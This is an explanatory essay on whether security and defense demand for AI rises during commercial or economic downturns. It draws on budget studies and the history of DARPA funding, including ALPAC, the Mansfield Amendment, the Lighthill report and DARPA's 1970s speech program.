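# Security and defense demand as a countercyclical force on AI development

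## What does it mean to say that security demand for AI is countercyclical?

Militaries have funded artificial intelligence (AI) for nearly as long as the field has existed, and intelligence services, police forces and border agencies now buy it too. Security demand is what all these agencies spend on AI, whether they fund research or buy finished products. Economists call spending countercyclical when it rises as the economy weakens. Similarly, security demand for AI is countercyclical if these agencies spend more on AI when private investors and customers spend less.

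The claim matters because the AI capabilities security agencies want most are surveillance, targeting (finding, identifying and selecting objects or people to attack) and autonomy (a machine's ability to carry out a task in a changing environment without continuous human direction). If their funding holds up while other funding falls, those capabilities may keep advancing when the rest of the field slows, and the next boom would start from a different mix of techniques.

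People in the field were already arguing about this in 1984. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop et al., 1985) records a panel at which Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, asked whether DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, would be a stabilizing force or would get government and business "a little bit too excited". Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among AI companies, but thought the government would maintain its funding throughout and probably increase it. Roger Schank, also of Yale, feared that large companies would lose patience with their own AI groups, their presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and defense funding would fall after business funding did.

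*The AI bubble in Defense*, a November 2025 commentary in Nextgov, presents a version of Ohlander's view. It suggests that if private investment in AI collapsed, defense organizations might take over basic AI research and direct it toward their own goals. It presents this as less certain in the United States, where federal support for basic science has been declining and the government might only follow the techniques that companies already favor.

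### The buyers and what they pay for

Security agencies pay for AI both by funding research and prototypes and by procuring products and services for use. IBM's first commercial computer, the 701, is an early case of procurement. IBM sold it almost entirely to government agencies and defense contractors, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM.

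Research funding can come decades before any sale. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, starting in 1971, to a program on understanding continuous speech. Two graduate students who worked on it at Carnegie Mellon University later founded Dragon Systems, which launched its general-purpose continuous dictation software in 1997.

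DARPA provided most of the American support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. The Department of Defense created it in 1958, as ARPA, partly in response to the Soviet Sputnik satellite. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) describes how it works. The agency runs no laboratories. About 100 program managers, generally hired for three to five years, devise programs, choose which proposals to fund and set milestones in advance. They need not consult outside reviewers. A project typically gets money for three to five years, long enough to find out whether the idea is feasible, and a manager who thinks it is failing can stop it quickly and move the funds elsewhere. In fiscal year 2020, industry performed 62 percent of the work and universities 18 percent. Other organizations then put the results into use. DARPA puts its budget for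 fiscal 2026 at $4.322 billion and its request for 2027 at $5.039 billion. The intelligence agencies have their own agency on the same model, IARPA. DARPA (2026) announced that its computing office had taken back the name Information Processing Techniques Office in May 2026. Under that name, the office had turned AI from scattered small projects into a large field in the 1960s.

This design makes DARPA's total budget a poor guide to its spending on AI, because managers can drop AI projects without changing the total. After inflation, the agency's funding in fiscal 2021 was within 3 percent of its 1996 level, although it had fallen by 23 percent and then risen by 43 percent in between. DARPA also doesn't represent security buyers in general, because it accounted for 3.3 percent of the Pentagon's research, development and testing money in 2021, and the Pentagon pays for finished equipment from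 other accounts.

### Which downturn?

"Countercyclical" must also refer to a particular cycle, and there are several possibilities. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which dates American recessions, requires a significant decline that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* states that a decline in one sector does not count. The most recent recession in NBER's chronology ran from February to April 2020.

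A commercial downturn in AI is a sharp fall in private investment in AI or in private sales of it, and it can happen while the rest of the economy grows. A cut in research funding is different because a sponsor decides to make it, and may do so for political reasons even when no market has fallen. For example, Vietnam-era worries about military power over universities led Congress to restrict ARPA to work with a direct military use.

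In the late 1980s, AI went through a commercial downturn and a research cut close together, for partly separate reasons. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, describes both. The market for expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, failed because most companies could not build the skills to use them. By 1989 the Digital Equipment Corporation, the best-known user, had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. DARPA gave up its flagship autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, after disappointing results and amid Reagan-era budget cuts. AI funding in South Korea rose steadily over the same years.

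An AI winter is a period when AI attracts less funding and interest. The label usually covers 1974 to 1980 and the years after 1987, though Haigh denies that there was a winter in the 1970s. At the 1984 panel, McDermott used the phrase for a worst case in which DARPA's Strategic Computing program collapses, the Japanese government leaves computing, every startup goes under, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI.

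Winters in this sense are a bad test of whether security funding persists. If a period counts as a winter partly because the military sponsor withdrew, anyone who studies only winters will naturally find that military funding fell. They will also miss any slump that military funding softened enough that nobody called it a winter. A fairer test is to identify commercial downturns first and then check how the agencies' spending changed.

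### Level and share

This section borrows its definitions from *When It Rains, It Pours* (Kaminsky, Reinhart and Végh, 2005), a study of economic policy in 104 countries. Government spending is countercyclical if it is higher in bad times and lower in good ones, procyclical if it is higher in good times and lower in bad ones, and acyclical if it does not vary systematically with the cycle. These definitions apply whatever the motive for the spending, so a war that happens to begin during a slump can make defense spending look countercyclical even if nobody meant to steady the economy.

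Kaminsky and colleagues also warn against judging whether spending is countercyclical by its share of national output. When output falls, that share rises if spending increases (countercyclical), stays the same, or falls more slowly than output (procyclical). They therefore rely on the level of spending instead.

Security agencies' share of AI spending can mislead in the same way, because whether their demand is countercyclical depends on the level of their spending. Their share measures how much of the field's work they pay for, which may matter more for the direction of AI.

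Suppose commercial spending on AI is 100 units a year, 98 on general AI and 2 on target recognition, which is software that picks out military objects in images. Security agencies spend 10 units a year, 2 on general AI and 8 on target recognition. Commercial spending then falls by 60 percent in both categories, while the agencies' spending stays the same.

| | General AI | Target recognition | All AI | Target recognition's share |
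|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 98 + 2 = 100 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 110 | 9.1% |
| After | 39.2 + 2 = 41.2 | 0.8 + 8 = 8.8 | 50 | 17.6% |

Funding for general AI falls by almost 59 percent and funding for target recognition by 12 percent. Target recognition's share of all spending nearly doubles, even though its funding has fallen and no agency has spent more. Acyclical demand is therefore enough to shift the mix of spending toward target recognition.

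Even procyclical security demand can raise target recognition's overall share of spending in a downturn, provided that it falls by a smaller fraction than commercial demand. The overall share is an average of the companies' 2 percent and the agencies' 80 percent, weighted by how much each side spends. If both sides divide their money as before, a smaller proportional cut by the agencies gives their 80 percent more weight. In the example, the share still rises to 13.6 percent if the agencies cut their budgets by 30 percent.

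To keep target recognition at its old level of 10 units, the agencies would have to replace the 1.2 units that companies withdrew. At their usual mix of spending, they would need to raise their budget from 10 units to 11.5, which is countercyclical demand in the strict sense. Replacing all the lost commercial money would mean raising it from 10 units to 70, so the claim that security agencies could sustain AI development as a whole is far stronger than the claim that they shift it toward their own priorities.

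The arithmetic is based on spending, which doesn't correspond exactly to the amount of research done. At the 1984 panel, Schank said an ARPA representative had told him the agency had more money than there were researchers to spend it on. Companies were offering people large sums to be developers, and ARPA could not raise salaries to compete. In a slump the same budget would presumably hire more people, so flat spending could pay for a growing amount of research.

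The example also separates target recognition from general AI, although in practice methods move between them. The Mark I Perceptron, the first practical implementation of an artificial neural network, came from image recognition research that US defense agencies funded in the hope of automating target recognition, as the Nextgov commentary notes. Neural networks now underlie most general AI. Methods moving the other way weaken the claim, because if target recognition depends on general methods, a slowdown in general AI will hold it back even if its own budget stays intact.

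### Three links

The full claim is that security spending persists through commercial downturns, favors particular capabilities, and changes what developers build. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true.

The claim that security demand persists would be false if, in a commercial downturn, the agencies cut their AI spending as deeply as companies did. The evidence has to concern AI spending specifically, because agencies can cut it while the total defense budget holds steady. DARPA's speech program is a small piece of evidence against the claim. The agency ended the program after five years without the follow-on it had intended, and didn't return to speech on a large scale until 1984, while IBM and other industrial groups kept investing.

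The second link would fail if the agencies divided their AI money much as everyone else does. Their spending would then cushion the whole field without shifting its direction. Something close to this happened in the 1960s. The National Research Council found that leading researchers could regard their first 10 to 15 years of DARPA money as free of immediate applications. Project MAC, a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget into AI with few specific objectives. Haigh is inclined to see the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. DARPA later moved toward applied work with military uses, so the link may hold in one decade and not in another, depending on what military sponsors asked for.

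It is hardest to test whether security agencies' money changes what developers build, because we can't observe what they would have built without it. One test would be to compare companies that won security contracts with similar companies that did not. If both groups went on to build the same things, the money did not change the direction of development, however steady it was. There is a reason to doubt that it does, since private actors working on commercial problems made the most important AI breakthroughs of roughly the past fifteen years.

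In speech recognition, by contrast, DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards held annual evaluations from the mid-1980s in which research groups ran their systems on the same carefully designed tasks. The groups came from industry and universities around the world, and some were not government contractors. Every participant quickly adopted the techniques that scored best, and those techniques moved into products. Critics thought the evaluations narrowed the range of approaches.

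## Does security spending rise when the economy turns down?

Governments do not usually raise defense spending because the economy is shrinking. In the United States, defense budgets follow wars and threats more than the business cycle. In much of Europe, downturns put pressure on defense budgets, and spending on equipment suffers more than spending on pay. Public research funding holds up better and may grow slightly during recessions in the most innovative countries. None of the studies behind these findings isolates AI, so they can show only how the budgets that fund it behave.

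### Military Keynesianism

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued that when private demand is too weak to keep people in work, the state can make up the shortfall by spending more. He remarked sardonically that "Pyramid-building, earthquakes, even wars may serve to increase wealth". Military Keynesianism is the thesis that states use arms spending for this purpose. If the thesis is right, every recession should push up security demand for AI. Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky (2025) explains in *Military Keynesianism?* that such spending is politically attractive because a government can use geopolitics to justify economic measures that free-market thinking would otherwise rule out.

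The thesis is that arms spending raises output and employment, and that governments spend more on arms because demand is weak. Only the second claim would make security demand countercyclical, but much of the research concerns the first.

An older, Marxist version of the argument held that capitalist economies produce more than their workers can afford to buy, and that military spending absorbs the surplus. According to Agostino, Dunne and Pieroni (2016), Ron Smith found this explanation inadequate in the first issue of the Cambridge Journal of Economics. Massimo Pivetti later argued in the same journal that American military spending helped sustain demand, and Smith and Paul Dunne replied to him.

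In *Military keynesianism*, Dunne (2013) reviewed the theories and analyzed the United States using several approaches. He concluded that the simple military Keynesian arguments still lack empirical support. He found that economists have not agreed on how military spending affects an economy, but that their work gives little reason to think it is a good form of stimulus.

This weakens the motive for countercyclical arms spending but doesn't remove it. A government might still raise defense spending in a slump because it wrongly expects a large economic effect, or because a weapons factory is in a district it needs to win. Testing whether governments do this therefore requires looking at what happened to defense budgets during downturns.

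### Wars and drawdowns in the United States

U.S. defense spending and the economy have often risen and fallen together, with defense spending apparently moving first. In *Unemployment Effects of Military Spending*, Hooker and Knetter (1994) report that unemployment fell by about 3 percentage points during the Korean War buildup and rose by nearly as much during the drawdown that followed. It fell again during the Vietnam buildup and rose soon after spending on that war declined.

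The big increases in military spending came with wars, and the government then cut that spending even as unemployment rose. This sequence fits the claim about effects but counts against the claim about behavior.

The end of the Cold War brought another drawdown. Forecasters expected defense's share of GDP to fall by 2.9 percentage points over 11 years, compared with 4.8 points over 10 years after Vietnam. Their models implied that this would add only one or two tenths of a percentage point a year to the unemployment rate. But in the four years to September 1992, the unemployment rate rose more than two and a half times as much in four of the states that depended most on defense purchases (Connecticut, Virginia, Massachusetts and California, taken together) as in the rest of the country.

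A few national episodes aren't enough to separate the effect of defense cuts from other events at the time, so Hooker and Knetter compared states. They used data on military contracts and unemployment in all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1963 to 1992. Their model controls for whatever affected every state in a given year and for lasting differences between states. They could then test whether unemployment rose more in states that lost more contracts.

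In the basic model, an extra $1,000 of contracts per resident, in 1987 dollars, lowered a state's unemployment rate by about half a percentage point. One of the most contract-dependent states received roughly $1,000 more per resident than one of the least dependent. Allowing heavily dependent states to respond more strongly than others raised the estimated national effect of the post-Cold War drawdown on unemployment by about 40 percent. These figures cover only procurement, which made up about 30 percent of military spending and less than half of the drawdown. Hooker later found, in *How Do Changes in Military Spending Affect the Economy?*, that large cutbacks had proportionally bigger effects on state economies than large contract awards did.

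Defense cuts can therefore cause a local downturn in which public and private funding fall together. California and Massachusetts were also centers of AI research, so a laboratory there could lose a military sponsor just as nearby companies stopped hiring. In the data, security demand then looks procyclical, even though the economy did not cause the cuts.

Economists often rely on this independence. Hooker and Knetter note that researchers use military spending to study the wider economy because that spending depends largely on non-economic factors. Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2025) make the same assumption in *The Fiscal Legacy of War*, which studies American federal budgets from 1931 to 2002. They call a year a boom if real GDP per person grew by more than 1.5 percent, and a bust otherwise.

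When defense took a larger share of GDP during the busts after 1937, the share going to transfers such as pensions and unemployment benefits rose by about the same amount. Federal taxes fell as a share of GDP, which suggests that the government borrowed. In booms, a defense buildup had almost no effect on transfers. A weak economy therefore need not force the United States to choose between arms and social spending. But we can't infer that weak growth caused the buildups, because the method assumes that it didn't. Part of the association may also be arithmetic, because of the problem with GDP shares that Kaminsky and colleagues identified.

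### Defense budgets in other countries

A country that borrows less easily than the United States has more reason to cut military spending in a downturn. Cappella Zielinski, Fordham and Schilde (2017), in *What goes up, must come down?*, asked whether the forces that raise military spending lower it symmetrically when they reverse. According to Granese and colleagues' summary of the results, economic growth does not, because military spending falls in downturns but stays stable in expansions. This counts against the claim that security demand persists through downturns.

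Binyam Solomon, a defense scientist at Canada's Department of National Defence, studied middle powers, which have some international influence but are not great powers. Their military spending tends to change by a larger percentage than their income, which he takes as a sign that countries seek military power partly for status. They also react to threats, so a recession would push their military budgets down while a new threat would push them up.

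In NATO and European Union countries, unemployment changes how governments divide their defense budgets more than it changes the total. These countries spend on average about 57 percent of their defense budgets on personnel and 16 percent on equipment. When unemployment rises by one percentage point, the personnel share rises by about 0.8 points the following year and the equipment share falls by almost as much. If unemployment rose by 3 points, the average country's equipment budget would shrink by around 15 percent, even if its total defense budget stayed the same.

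These estimates use changes in house prices to isolate changes in unemployment that defense policy did not cause. The method is imperfect because a housing crash also reduces tax revenue, which may itself affect defense budgets. Simpler regressions covering 30 countries from 2004 to 2018 give smaller effects in the same direction.

Most European countries have little or no defense industry, which probably explains the pattern. Buying a foreign surveillance drone creates few jobs at home, while protecting soldiers' pay supports local spending immediately. Governments can do this without hiring anyone, by sparing personnel from cuts. This is a kind of military Keynesianism, but it works against AI because money spent on payroll is not available for new systems.

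The effect on total defense spending is smaller. Each percentage-point rise in unemployment lowers it by about 0.03 percent of GDP, or a little over 1 percent of the defense budget in a country that spends 2 percent of GDP on defense. Across 153 countries, unemployment has no statistically significant relationship with defense's share of GDP. Spending could still be procyclical, because if the share stays the same, spending falls when GDP does.

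### Why companies cut research in a recession

Research budgets may behave differently from defense budgets as a whole, and the claim also depends on what companies do. In theory, research costs a company less in a recession because it has fewer orders to fill, so it gives up less profit when it moves people from current production to long-term projects.

Most evidence nevertheless shows that business research is procyclical. *Public R&D Investment in Economic Crises* (Pellens, Peters and colleagues, 2021) reviews the reasons. Companies pay for research mainly with cash from sales, because lenders find research hard to judge, and that cash shrinks when demand falls. Customers also become less willing to pay extra for new products, so companies delay launches and the research leading up to them. Uncertainty makes managers put off decisions too.

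A company that expects rivals to copy its invention quickly will also want to introduce it in a boom, when the brief period before imitation is worth most. In American data from 1975 to 2002, Fabrizio and Tsolmon found that research was more procyclical in industries where innovations become obsolete fast. Commercial AI seems to be such an industry.

Companies with ample finance are the exception. In a study of about 13,000 French firms between 1993 and 2004, Aghion and colleagues found that firms without credit constraints invested countercyclically in research. Among constrained firms, research became more procyclical as credit tightened. Studies of Slovenian and Spanish firms found the same for unconstrained firms.

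A technology company with large cash reserves might therefore continue its AI research through a recession, while a startup that depends on outside investors has to cut back, as many did when venture capital fell in 2022 and 2023. The rich company may then provide the stability that the claim attributes to the military, though it would choose different projects than the military would.

### What governments do with public research money

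*Public R&D investment in economic crises* (Pellens, Peters and colleagues, 2024) is the best test of whether governments make up for these private cuts. It is the version of the same study published in the journal *Research Policy*, and it covers 29 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1995 to 2019. It uses data on both the money governments budgeted for research and the government money that laboratories, universities and companies reported spending.

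Pellens and colleagues related public research spending to GDP growth, controlling for the previous year's research spending, the size of the economy, the government's budget balance and debt, and long-term interest rates. On average, public research spending was procyclical. An extra percentage point of GDP growth was associated with 0.45 percent more government-financed research and 0.34 percent larger research budgets. The gap suggests that governments' actual research spending follows the economy more closely than they plan.

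They then separated recessions, defined as years when GDP fell, from other years. They also grouped countries by rank in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into leaders (the top ten), followers (the next 13) and moderate innovators (the rest). The table gives the change in the growth rate of government-financed research, in percentage points, for each extra percentage point of GDP growth. Positive numbers indicate procyclical spending and negative numbers indicate countercyclical spending.

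| Countries | Outside recessions | In recessions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.49 | 0.28 (not significant) |
| Leaders | 0.25 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Followers | 0.29 | 0.86 (not significant) |
| Moderate innovators | 0.86 | 0.36 (not significant) |

Pellens and colleagues conclude that public research spending is acyclical in recessions on average and countercyclical among the leaders. But the margin of error for the average runs from about −0.5 to 1.1, so governments as a group could have been compensating for private cuts or making substantial cuts of their own.

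The estimate for the leaders is clearer but small. It implies that if GDP fell by 3 percent, public research would grow about 1.4 percentage points faster than if GDP had not changed. In the previous section's example, security agencies needed a 15 percent increase just to keep target recognition at its old level.

Government funding for research inside companies did not follow the economy over the whole business cycle, while funding for universities and government institutes rose and fell with it. If defense research follows the same pattern, funding for AI contractors would be safer in a recession than funding for university laboratories. DARPA's projects go mostly to industry, so their funding may be steadier than public research funding in general.

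### Is defense research an exception?

Unlike the 2024 article, the 2021 version separates defense research from civil research. Pellens and colleagues divided research budgets into defense and six civil categories, estimated how each category's share changed over the business cycle, and found no significant change in how the budgets were divided. Pellens, Peters and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in *Public Investment in R&D in Reaction to Economic Crises* (2018), using an earlier sample of 26 countries.

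If defense keeps its share of public research, defense research rises and falls roughly with the total. These results show no sign that governments protect it while cutting civil science.

This evidence is weak for the countries that matter most to military AI. Defense took less than 7 percent of the average research budget in the 2021 sample, so the result comes largely from countries that do little military research, although the highest figure was 54 percent. For the group that included the United States, the estimate suggests that defense's share fell in recessions, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change. The defense category also excludes civilian research funded by defense ministries, which could include some AI work with no immediate military use.

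The classification of the United States has also changed. In 2024, Pellens and colleagues placed it among the innovation leaders with eight other countries, including Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and found that spending in this group was countercyclical in recessions. In 2021, they grouped it with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan and Switzerland. They found no significant relationship in recessions for that group, and its government-financed research shrank on average in recession years. The United States had only two recession years between 1995 and 2017. Their definition excludes 2001 because American GDP still grew over the full year.

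### The United States and other countries

American defense spending as a whole is best described as acyclical. Its large postwar swings came from wars and the end of the Cold War, and the economy seems to have responded to these swings more than it caused them. Spending and employment fell together after Korea and Vietnam, which makes those drawdowns procyclical by timing alone, but that timing gives little reason to expect the next recession to bring either a cut or an increase in defense spending. American public research spending is either acyclical or weakly countercyclical, and the evidence isn't enough to tell which.

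"Procyclical" better describes security spending in most other countries. Among European allies, this is especially true of equipment spending, which would fund many AI systems. The innovation leaders are a partial exception, but only in research spending.

A war that began during a recession could make security demand countercyclical while the war lasted, but AI developers could not count on the same help in a recession without a war.

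These labels describe how spending responds to the wider economy. In an AI slump without a recession, tax revenue would largely hold up, so governments would have one less major reason to cut defense and research. Even a country with procyclical defense spending might keep buying AI through such a slump. Police and border agencies are harder to classify because none of these studies examines them separately, and some of these agencies depend on local budgets, as police surveillance in China often does.

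## Did military sponsors cause or cushion the AI cutbacks of 1966 to 1980?

Military sponsors caused more of these cutbacks than they cushioned. They helped end American funding for machine translation, moved money out of robotics, and dropped a large speech program that may have met its targets. The damage was narrower than the label "AI winter" suggests, because the leading laboratories seem to have kept most of their funding and the wider field kept growing.

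These years don't allow a direct test of the countercyclical claim. There were very few AI products to sell before 1980, so there was no commercial market whose collapse military money could have offset. The period does give some idea of how steady a military sponsor is when a field has few other backers.

### One sponsor above all

AI began with private help. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, and researchers from Bell Laboratories and IBM gave its young organizers credibility. IBM soon lost interest. According to the National Research Council, IBM staff argued strongly against broad support for AI in an internal report from about 1960.

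The armed services were already paying for much AI research. The Air Force funded nearly all of the Logic Theorist through RAND, a research organization that served it. Many people regard the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems, as the first successful AI program. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project at MIT in 1957 based on a spoken agreement with the director of a military-funded laboratory, who gave them "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch".

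Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of that money went to MIT and Stanford. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, made few grants for computing research.

ARPA's expansion after IBM's retreat looks like an early case of cushioning because it gave researchers a replacement sponsor, but there is no sign that ARPA set out to provide one. J.C.R. Licklider, the first director of ARPA's computing office, backed AI because he thought it was a key to advanced command-and-control systems, which commanders use to gather information and direct their forces.

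Dependence on military funding was normal at the time. Military agencies supplied about 80 percent of federal research and development money in the 1950s, and they paid for most computing projects. AI was more vulnerable to losing that funding than other kinds of computing because it had no products with clear commercial potential. Haigh thinks this was perhaps the main reason it failed to attract other sponsors. AI also needed large, expensive computers, and a handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the early work. If one sponsor withdrew, those laboratories had few other sources of money.

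### Machine translation

Machine translation, the automatic translation of text between human languages, was the first line of work to lose its funding. Military agencies had supported it generously from early on. In 1966 a scientific panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), issued a damning report on the field's progress, and American funding dried up. Haigh recounts that the Department of Defense, the CIA and the NSF sponsored the panel.

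Two of the three sponsors were security agencies, and they had asked for the review. No market had crashed, and no recession had forced them to act. The military side therefore bears much of the responsibility for this cut. But a civilian agency had sponsored the same panel, so the episode is little evidence that military sponsors were more fickle than civilian ones.

Research funding for machine translation ended after 1966. An agency that stops paying for translation research can still buy or run translation software, and that demand would keep existing methods in use without producing many new ones. We therefore can't infer from the loss of research money whether security agencies had stopped wanting machine translation.

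### The Mansfield Amendment

The next pressure came from Congress, where Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, objected that university scientists depended on the military for at least as much money as they got from NSF. By his figures, the Pentagon's request for fiscal 1970 included $311 million for basic research of the kind universities traditionally do, compared with $277 million for NSF. He suggested reducing the Pentagon's support for academic research to a quarter of NSF's by the end of fiscal 1971, according to *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*, a February 1970 news report in Physics Today. He added that it would not be a national calamity if total support for academic research fell as a result.

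His amendment became law on November 19, 1969, as section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*. It barred the Pentagon from spending the money authorized by that act on any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

Haigh instead dates the decisive law to 1973 and mentions ARPA's renaming as DARPA alongside it, but the statutes support a date of 1969. The defense authorization act of November 1973, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 93-155* (1973), does not require research to be militarily relevant. DARPA dates its renaming to 1972.

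By 1973 Congress had already loosened the rule. Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970), passed less than a year after the original amendment, required only a "potential relationship to a military function or operation" and left that judgment to the Secretary of Defense. Unlike the strict test, it applied to money from any act. Scientists who complained about the Mansfield Amendment in the mid-1970s were probably affected more by the caution it had created among their sponsors than by its original wording.

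Even the strict test cut little funding at first. Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, to find out how the Pentagon had applied it. *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research* (1970) reports that the military services and defense agencies reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects, and the services disqualified 434 of them. Of these, 220 had fiscal 1970 funding, totaling $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of the money available for basic research that year. The services had already committed most of it, and they canceled plans to spend the remaining $2.2 million. The auditors warned that a single year's figure understates the loss, because many of the projects had run for years and would probably have continued.

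The disqualified projects included work in nuclear physics and abstract mathematics, and a study of tooth decay that the Navy dropped because most of its personnel did not serve long enough for the results to matter. ARPA disqualified no projects. It used fewer levels of review than the services did and interpreted the law more broadly. The auditors questioned some of its choices, including a project of nearly $9.6 million to develop computer tools for behavioral science, which seemed to them closer to NSF's job. Officials in the services told the auditors that nearly any project could be made to appear relevant to a military mission with the right wording.

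An ordinary budget cut did more harm that year than the amendment. Donald MacArthur, a deputy director in the Pentagon's research office, told Physics Today that the amendment would cost less than the 13 to 15 percent reduction the Pentagon already had to make in basic and applied research. He also admitted that the test of military relevance was flexible. It was hard to connect a project to a specific military function in one step, he said, "but I could show it in three steps".

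The phrases name the capabilities that security agencies favor. One Army research office took "military function" to mean things like surveillance, target acquisition, night vision and firepower. The Office of Naval Research gave its staff a list that began with surveillance, and the Air Force offered airborne surveillance and target acquisition as examples. A scientist who wanted to keep a grant had good reason to use these words. It is less clear whether the research changed along with its description. GAO checked a selection of the Army's statements and found that they generally cited broad areas of military need but left out the specific function, which suggests that at first much of the change was only in the wording.

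The amendment had practical effects. The National Research Council describes a swift decline in some of the military's support for basic research, and the Pentagon transferred several of its basic computer science programs to NSF. The heads of ARPA's computing office now had to justify AI by its immediate usefulness to the military. The amendment therefore affected AI mainly by changing what program managers felt able to defend.

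### Lighthill, Heilmeier and the demand for results

ARPA had begun to supervise AI more closely before the amendment could have had much effect. Lawrence Roberts, who took over the computing office in 1969, gave AI a formal program with its own line in the budget. Until then, much of the money had been included in larger projects, where few outsiders would notice it. The separate line meant Roberts had to defend AI to the Pentagon and Congress, and some members of Congress wanted to know why the military was paying for work on chess and checkers.

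Researchers felt constrained, and to some extent they were. But the National Research Council concluded that the flow of AI money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much", although demand for interim reports and tangible results grew. This conclusion is more an informed judgment than a measurement, because the council's study relies mainly on published accounts and interviews with leaders of AI centers, makes little use of the agencies' own records, and gives annual spending figures only from 1984.

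In Britain the cutback came from a civilian sponsor, the Science Research Council. It commissioned a survey of AI from James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in the field. According to Haigh, the survey was specifically meant to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important center of AI research. In his 1973 report, Lighthill endorsed practical work on industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain. He opposed ambitious projects that tried to unite the two in a new science of machine intelligence, and he was especially critical of robotics.

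Haigh considers it unclear how, or even whether, an attack on one controversial laboratory caused an international collapse in AI funding. The usual account is that British support collapsed after the attack and sponsors elsewhere became alarmed. The attack had at least some effect in Washington, where the Department of Defense set up its own panel to assess DARPA's AI program. The panel included several leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions as Lighthill.

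George Heilmeier, then a senior Pentagon research official, read its conclusions. He had been a research manager at the electronics company RCA and later became DARPA's director. According to the National Research Council, the British and American reviews led DARPA to move money out of robotics and toward what the sociologist James Fleck called "mission-oriented direct research, rather than basic undirected research". The agency now started from a military need and judged a laboratory by its progress toward meeting it, where before it had left laboratories largely free to choose their problems. Saul Amarel, a leading AI researcher, disputed that Lighthill had much to do with this, maintaining that the report "didn't affect this country".

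The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) suffered most from the turn against robotics because it had committed heavily to the field. In 1966 its researchers set out to develop "automatons capable of gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment", and they built a mobile robot called Shakey. The work required basic research on planning, language and machine vision, and some of the results have lasted. SRI still faced heavy criticism once its sponsor expected something closer to a finished machine.

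DARPA continued to fund some basic AI research during the cutbacks. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020) includes a recollection by David Israel, a philosopher whom the contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) approached in the spring of 1978. BBN was then running a large DARPA project on how a computer should represent knowledge in order to understand ordinary language. Israel's job was to work out a precise theory of meaning for the project's notation, which was far removed from any military application. He considered DARPA's continued funding essential to basic research on the subject. He is not a neutral witness, since the agency's money drew him into the field, but the project's existence is evidence that DARPA had not abandoned undirected work by 1978.

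### Speech Understanding Research

DARPA's five-year speech program shows how the demand for results could end work that was going fairly well. Roberts started it in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He recalled that its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had told him no one could make a computer understand human speech.

Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. The budget was $3 million a year, roughly four times what MIT's Project MAC had been spending on AI. Most of it supported five main groups, including teams at Carnegie Mellon, SRI and BBN.

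At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems and BBN one. Nobody tested a fourth, which SRI had developed with the System Development Corporation. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them. The program's organizers had not fully worked out at the start how they would measure performance, so people could disagree about whether Harpy had passed. Some researchers, including managers at DARPA, believed that the whole program had failed, and DARPA refused the follow-on.

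Licklider's explanation was that the program had met its main objectives without producing a "conspicuously good demonstrable device". He thought DARPA had been right to stimulate the field, but that "it wasn't really time yet to drive for a workable system". Other observers took the episode as a warning against imposing short-term goals on an immature subject. Like Licklider, they blamed DARPA's expectations more than the research.

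Companies continued speech research during the gap. James and Janet Baker, the Carnegie Mellon students who later founded Dragon Systems, went to IBM in 1975 because it was one of the few organizations working on large-vocabulary continuous speech. Their method used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of probable steps and estimate the words that most likely produced the sounds. The National Research Council notes that the theory is often credited to two mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so defense research may have supplied the idea that a commercial laboratory then continued to develop. Companies could also withdraw support. The Bakers left IBM in 1979 for a subsidiary of Exxon, and Exxon quit the speech business less than three years later.

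For the eight years or so before DARPA returned, private money did more to cushion a military withdrawal than the other way round.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Writing in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues against a winter in the 1970s mainly by citing the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The group had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after the years usually described as the darkest of the winter, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books over the decade.

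These figures make it hard to believe that the field as a whole was shrinking, but they are weaker evidence about funding. Joining an interest group costs far less than running a laboratory, and membership can rise while grants fall, especially if the new members are students or people from neighboring fields who are just curious. Haigh presents the numbers as a first step and suspects that student enrollments and counts of researchers and publications would show the same trend.

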